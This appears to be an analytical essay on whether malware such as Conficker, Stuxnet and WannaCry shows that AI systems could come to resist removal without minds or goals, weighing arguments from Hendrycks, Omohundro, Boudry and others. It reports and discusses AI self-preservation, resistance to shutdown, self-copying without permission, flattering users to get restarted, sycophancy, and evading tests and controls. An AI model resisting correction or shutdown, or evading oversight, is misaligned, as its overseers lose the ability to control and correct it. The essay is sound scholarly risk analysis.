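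Few people seem to state the argument from malware outright. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close. It cites Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry, concludes that "We have never been able to eradicate malware by simply pulling a plug", and notes that AI models are also files, which people can copy to countless places. But some of the other dangers it describes, such as an AI that flatters a hobbyist into restarting it, involve a system that pursues a plan. The post is about how hard such a system would be to remove, and it does not claim that self-protection arises without an agent.

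A commenter on the post wrote that a typical virus takes up a few megabytes at most, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 takes up 400 gigabytes and would not fit on a typical laptop. WannaCry's file was about 3.7 megabytes, so the model is more than 100,000 times larger. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the worm would take about a third of a second to copy and the model about nine hours. The size of large AI models is a good reason to doubt that they could hide on home computers as worms do. Size matters less for copying between data centres, which have faster connections and far more storage.

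Other writers use biology to make the point about minds. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems could become selfish without anyone intending it. By selfish he means spreading one's own information at the expense of others. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to reach the animal's liver but has no plan for doing so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly mentions biological viruses that evolve new surface proteins, which get them past their hosts' defences.

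The best-known argument that AI systems would protect themselves is about agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including one toward self-protection, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His reasoning starts from systems that seek goals, so it does not apply to a worm without goals.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry also compares malware to AI, but to reassure his readers. He calls computer viruses "the closest analogue to feral AIs", meaning AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. He argues that decades of competition between virus writers and defenders have not led to catastrophe.

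### The argument in its best form

Since the argument is rarely set out in full, it is worth stating as strongly as possible:

1. A worm has no mind and no goals.
2. Some worms resist removal and do serious harm.
3. So a program can resist removal and do serious harm without a mind or goals.
4. Worms that are hard to remove tend to last longer, and unrelated worms have similar defences.
5. So programs that spread tend to acquire defences, even if nobody aims at this.
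6. AI systems also come in many versions, and some versions spread more than others.
7. So AI systems may come to resist removal, even if they have no minds and nobody wants them to resist.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, and it is enough to answer Searle if his point was that a program without motives cannot be dangerous. However, step 5 does not follow from step 4. Unrelated worms might have similar defences because their authors faced similar problems, in which case somebody did intend the defences. Step 5 is a much stronger claim than step 3, since it rules out the involvement of any mind, not just a mind in the worm.

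### Three claims and the cases behind them

People who cite malware may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Harm without a mind.** A mindless program can resist removal and do harm.
- **Defences without an author.** Such resistance arises with no agent aiming at it.
- **Same defences, different ends.** Agents with different ends equip their tools with the same defences.

The table shows how far the main cases support each of them.

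| Case | Harm without a mind | Defences without an author | Same defences, different ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker | Strong support | None, since its authors wrote the defences | Some: its authors were probably after money |
| Stuxnet | Strong support | None | Some: it also evaded security products, but for sabotage |
| Programs that remove rivals, such as Netsky, SpyEye and Mirai | Strong support | None | The best support, with four or five probably separate inventions |
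| Word macro viruses | Some support | Weak: accidents changed them, but nobody has measured an advantage | None |
| WannaCry | Strong support | Partial: people disabled the kill switch, and selection probably spread the altered copies | Little |
| Tierra and Avida | None, since the programs stayed in the laboratory | Strong, but only in environments built for evolution | None |

Malware clearly shows that a mindless program can do harm, but this is a modest claim, since a landmine can also kill people without a mind. Worms also show that a mindless program can spread to millions of computers and remain there for years, though Conficker lasted as long as it did partly because many owners neither installed the patch nor replaced their machines.

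There is little evidence for malware defences without an author. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, helps describe what is missing, using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In a clear case, there is plenty of variation, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends mainly on an individual's own features rather than luck. The paper lists most computer viruses as a marginal case because some leave more copies than others but there is no source of variation.

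Conficker is marginal in other ways too, because its code was brittle and a copy's survival depended heavily on the computer's owner. Macro viruses come closer to a clear case, but there is no evidence that their accidental changes made much difference to their success.

Malware is most useful as evidence that people with different goals build in the same defences. Netsky, SpyEye and Mirai had writers who wanted different things from other people's computers, but all three programs removed competing malware. This is instrumental convergence, with the human writers as the agents. It is a weak test of the thesis, because the writers could learn from one another and many of them wanted money. Researchers also tend to write about malware that was hard to remove, which makes defences seem more common than they are.

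The exceptions also fit instrumental convergence. An agent that values something only as a means should give it up when it is no longer useful. Conficker E deleted itself on a fixed date, and Stuxnet stopped spreading after a set date. Their developers apparently protected these programs for as long as they expected to need them.

None of this shows that an AI system would reason from ends to means as the worms' authors did. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, disputes that part of the thesis, objecting that the argument from instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

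### Borrowed purposes

A burglar alarm protects a house without having a mind, but it isn't evidence that protection arises without one, because a householder wanted to keep burglars out and an engineer designed the alarm to help. Similarly, Conficker blocked security websites because its creators wanted to keep using the infected machines, so the worm's apparent purpose came from them.

Boudry makes this objection about AI systems that people might select for attacking others or for holding users' attention. He says such systems could do a lot of harm, but their purposes would "still derive from human adversaries with bad intentions".

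One could reply that having a purpose is just behaving in a certain way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name "intentional stance" for explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Boudry and Friederich note that this works even for simple software such as a chess program. If Conficker behaved as if it wanted to survive, perhaps it does not matter that its authors programmed that behaviour.

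But treating Conficker as if it wanted to survive leads to wrong predictions. A program with that goal should not let another program replace it or delete itself. Conficker accepted any update with its authors' signature, and version E deleted itself. We predict its behaviour much better by supposing that its authors wanted to control the machines. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels. Breeders' tastes already explain the dogs' floppy ears, without supposing that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing them.

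The objection is weaker for some of the programs that are still around. The damaged form of WannaCry could not earn anyone a ransom. Somebody may have had a reason for altering it, but as far as anyone knows, its continued spread served no one. Conficker B went on blocking security websites for years after its creators stopped sending updates. A program can keep carrying out a purpose it got from a person after that person has lost interest or control. Stuxnet's operators had lost control of it by the end of August 2010, almost two years before it was due to stop spreading.

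So the objection gives us a good reason to reject step 5 of the argument from malware, because the worms' defences came from people. But it doesn't affect step 3, because a worm whose purposes come from people can be just as harmful and as hard to remove.

### Does the origin matter to the victim?

Someone whose computer is infected might reasonably say that it makes no difference who or what produced the worm's defences. Hendrycks similarly defines selfishness by its effects rather than by intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts the behaviour of an AI system that leaves many people without jobs as selfish, even if the system does not know what a human is.

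Where a program's defences come from doesn't change the harm it does on a given day, but over a longer period it affects how those defences will change when people try to remove the program. Conficker's authors responded within weeks when its domains were blocked, but after they stopped sending updates, its defences stayed the same.

Defences that come from selection can keep improving without a designer. In a 2026 paper on AI systems that could evolve, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels liken attempts to control such systems to the use of antibiotics. Boudry quotes their warning that imperfect control would favour the systems best at evading it.

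Suppose that each attempt to remove a program destroys 99% of ordinary copies but only half of resistant ones, and that the survivors multiply again between attempts. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies then grows fiftyfold each time. If one copy in a million is resistant at the start, most copies will be resistant after four attempts. If no copy is resistant, the survivors of the fourth attempt will be as easy to remove as the original copies. As far as anyone has reported, Conficker had no such resistant copies after its authors stopped updating it.

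Whether a program's self-protection was designed or selected therefore matters to the people defending against the program. They can sometimes stop an author from improving it by making an arrest or taking away the profit. If selection is improving it, an arrest will not help, and removing most of the copies may make the rest harder to remove.

### Is design a kind of trial and error?

Another way to defend the argument is to deny that design and selection are fundamentally different. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thinking works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people try out ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep those that do. He thought that even foresight depends on knowledge gained from earlier trials. For example, Conficker's developers could expect a removal tool because security companies had released such tools for earlier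 worms.

Dennett also saw a continuum between blind evolution and design. Boudry and Friederich explain that he described human culture as becoming gradually less Darwinian, as new ideas come more from directed search and less from random changes, and people better understand what they are doing. Both design and blind selection can meet Lewontin's conditions, which do not specify what produces the variation or why some variants leave more copies. If malware writers keep the versions that work best, their programs could therefore count as evolving by natural selection in this broad sense.

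Boudry and Friederich accept that selection by breeders can count as natural selection, and regard the question as merely verbal. They object to using the term in a broad sense at the start of an argument and a narrow one at the end. Blind selection tends to produce creatures that look after themselves, but breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs. The argument from malware could easily contain the same mistake. If "selection" includes the choices of malware writers, then showing that selection produced a worm's defences does not show that nobody intended them.

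Campbell's point is also about how people learn, and Conficker's authors learned mostly from the failures of other programs. Even if foresight comes from earlier trial and error, a person who has it can build a defence into a program before the program needs it.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People who breed from their best animals may gradually change the breed without planning to. Something like this may have happened with Mirai, whose routine for removing rivals spread with the rest of its published code. Mirai's creators deliberately wrote the defence, but perhaps nobody set out to make it common. This is the best support that authored malware gives for an agentless process, though the process spreads existing defences and doesn't invent them.

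### Does the argument need malware at all?

Many biological defences evolved without a designer. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe bacteria that mark their own DNA with small chemical tags and cut up any DNA without them. Some viruses that infect bacteria have evolved to carry the same tags, so the bacteria don't cut their DNA. Herpes viruses wrap themselves in membrane taken from the cells they infect, which makes them harder for the immune system to recognise.

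These examples are much better evidence than Conficker that self-protection can arise without an agent. Tierra and Avida show that this can also happen in software. Malware would have added something important by showing it in ordinary programs on ordinary networks, but that evidence is missing.

Living things also have a much better supply of variation. According to figures that Boudry and Friederich cite, cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one error for every ten billion base pairs (the units of DNA length) they copy. At that rate, copying a genome of three billion base pairs, about the size of ours, could still produce an average of 0.3 errors. The ordinary worm in the earlier example had an error in only one copy in a million.

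Someone who relies on biology instead of malware therefore has to show that AI systems are like living things in the relevant ways. Hendrycks tries to do this with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some spread more than others. He imagines one AI system that is easy to switch off and another that is so tied to an organisation's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The organisation is more likely to keep the second, so over time hard-to-remove systems would become more common.

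Resistance to removal could plausibly spread this way without any system wanting it. But Hendrycks goes too far when he says that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to spread. A program can last without being able to spread, as Conficker C did. A company could also make millions of copies of an AI system that is easy to switch off, if its customers prefer that.

### Which side does AI training resemble?

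Conficker's programmers wrote the names of the websites it should block into the worm. Developers do not normally write self-protection into a language model in this way. Training adjusts a model's billions of numbers in small steps, each calculated to make its output score better on examples or human ratings. Copying errors in a worm differ from these adjustments because they occur regardless of whether they would improve the worm.

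Training is not quite design either, in the sense used here. Developers choose what to reward, but they cannot foresee every habit that will earn a high score. Hendrycks gives the example of a model that learns to tell people what they expect to hear, because the people rating its answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Nobody intends this result, and it can arise without many copies competing. Training is therefore closest to the directed variation in malware that uses a language model to write new code.

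A tendency to resist being switched off could in principle arise in the same way, if it accompanied something that developers rewarded. We can't judge from malware how likely this is, because worms are not trained. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request or permission. They see this as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, though they agree that the self-copying did not result from evolution. Boudry, by contrast, attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models largely to their ability to continue a story.

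Developers also choose between finished models, and this is more like breeding. Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and argue that AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decide which systems to develop and release, and they have reasons to reject any that seem deceptive or power-seeking. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

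Breeders can make mistakes too. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The Avida programs that evolved a way round Ofria's test illustrate this risk. Those that got past it reproduced by themselves for many generations, whereas an AI developer who later discovers such behaviour can retrain or withdraw the model.

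Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that people select farm animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control. People select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control, which shows that greater ability does not always bring a desire for independence. But a chess computer can only choose moves in a game, so it could not resist being switched off even if resisting would help it win. A system that can run programs and send messages is a much better test.

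The same exchange raises a question that malware can help answer. Müller and his co-authors point out that many people can copy and modify publicly available AI models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry compares this to thousands of farmers breeding crops and dogs in the past. He suggests that having so many breeders with different tastes would make it less likely that AI systems all became selfish.

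The history of malware gives some reason to doubt this. Malware writers also worked without central control and wanted different things, but several independently designed their malware to remove rivals because this was useful to each of them. If many people who modify AI systems find it useful for a system to keep running when others try to stop it, they could likewise build in that resistance, without any need for blind selection. However, malware writers had an unusually strong reason to resist removal, because they were using other people's computers without permission. Most people who modify an AI system run it on computers they own or rent, and they want to be able to stop it themselves.

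Some AI development already uses variation and selection more directly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model modifies programs that write code, and the system tests the new versions to decide which to modify further. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards evolution outside human control. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions succeed. In this respect the system resembles the programmer who tried forty versions of a worm and chose among them, though here a machine makes and tests the versions.

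To make such distinctions usable by regulators, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing an AI deployment's capacity to evolve, looking at the whole system around the model as well as the model itself. This is sensible, because whether something can evolve depends as much on how it is copied and altered as on what it can do.

Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. By that standard, Conficker A was feral from its release, because nobody decided which machines it would infect. Yet it kept the defences its authors had given it and, as far as anyone knows, gained no others. This is consistent with Boudry and Friederich's view that feral AI systems could start to evolve only if there were also a source of variation.

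This also weakens Boudry's case for expecting defenders to keep up with feral AI systems as they have with computer viruses. He mentions viruses that change their own code, but those mostly change only how their code looks, and people wrote nearly all the new behaviour that defenders have had to deal with. Decades without a catastrophe are evidence that defenders can usually cope with human authors, who need time to write each new version and often want the infected computers to keep working. They are much weaker evidence that defenders could cope with programs that could develop new defences by themselves.
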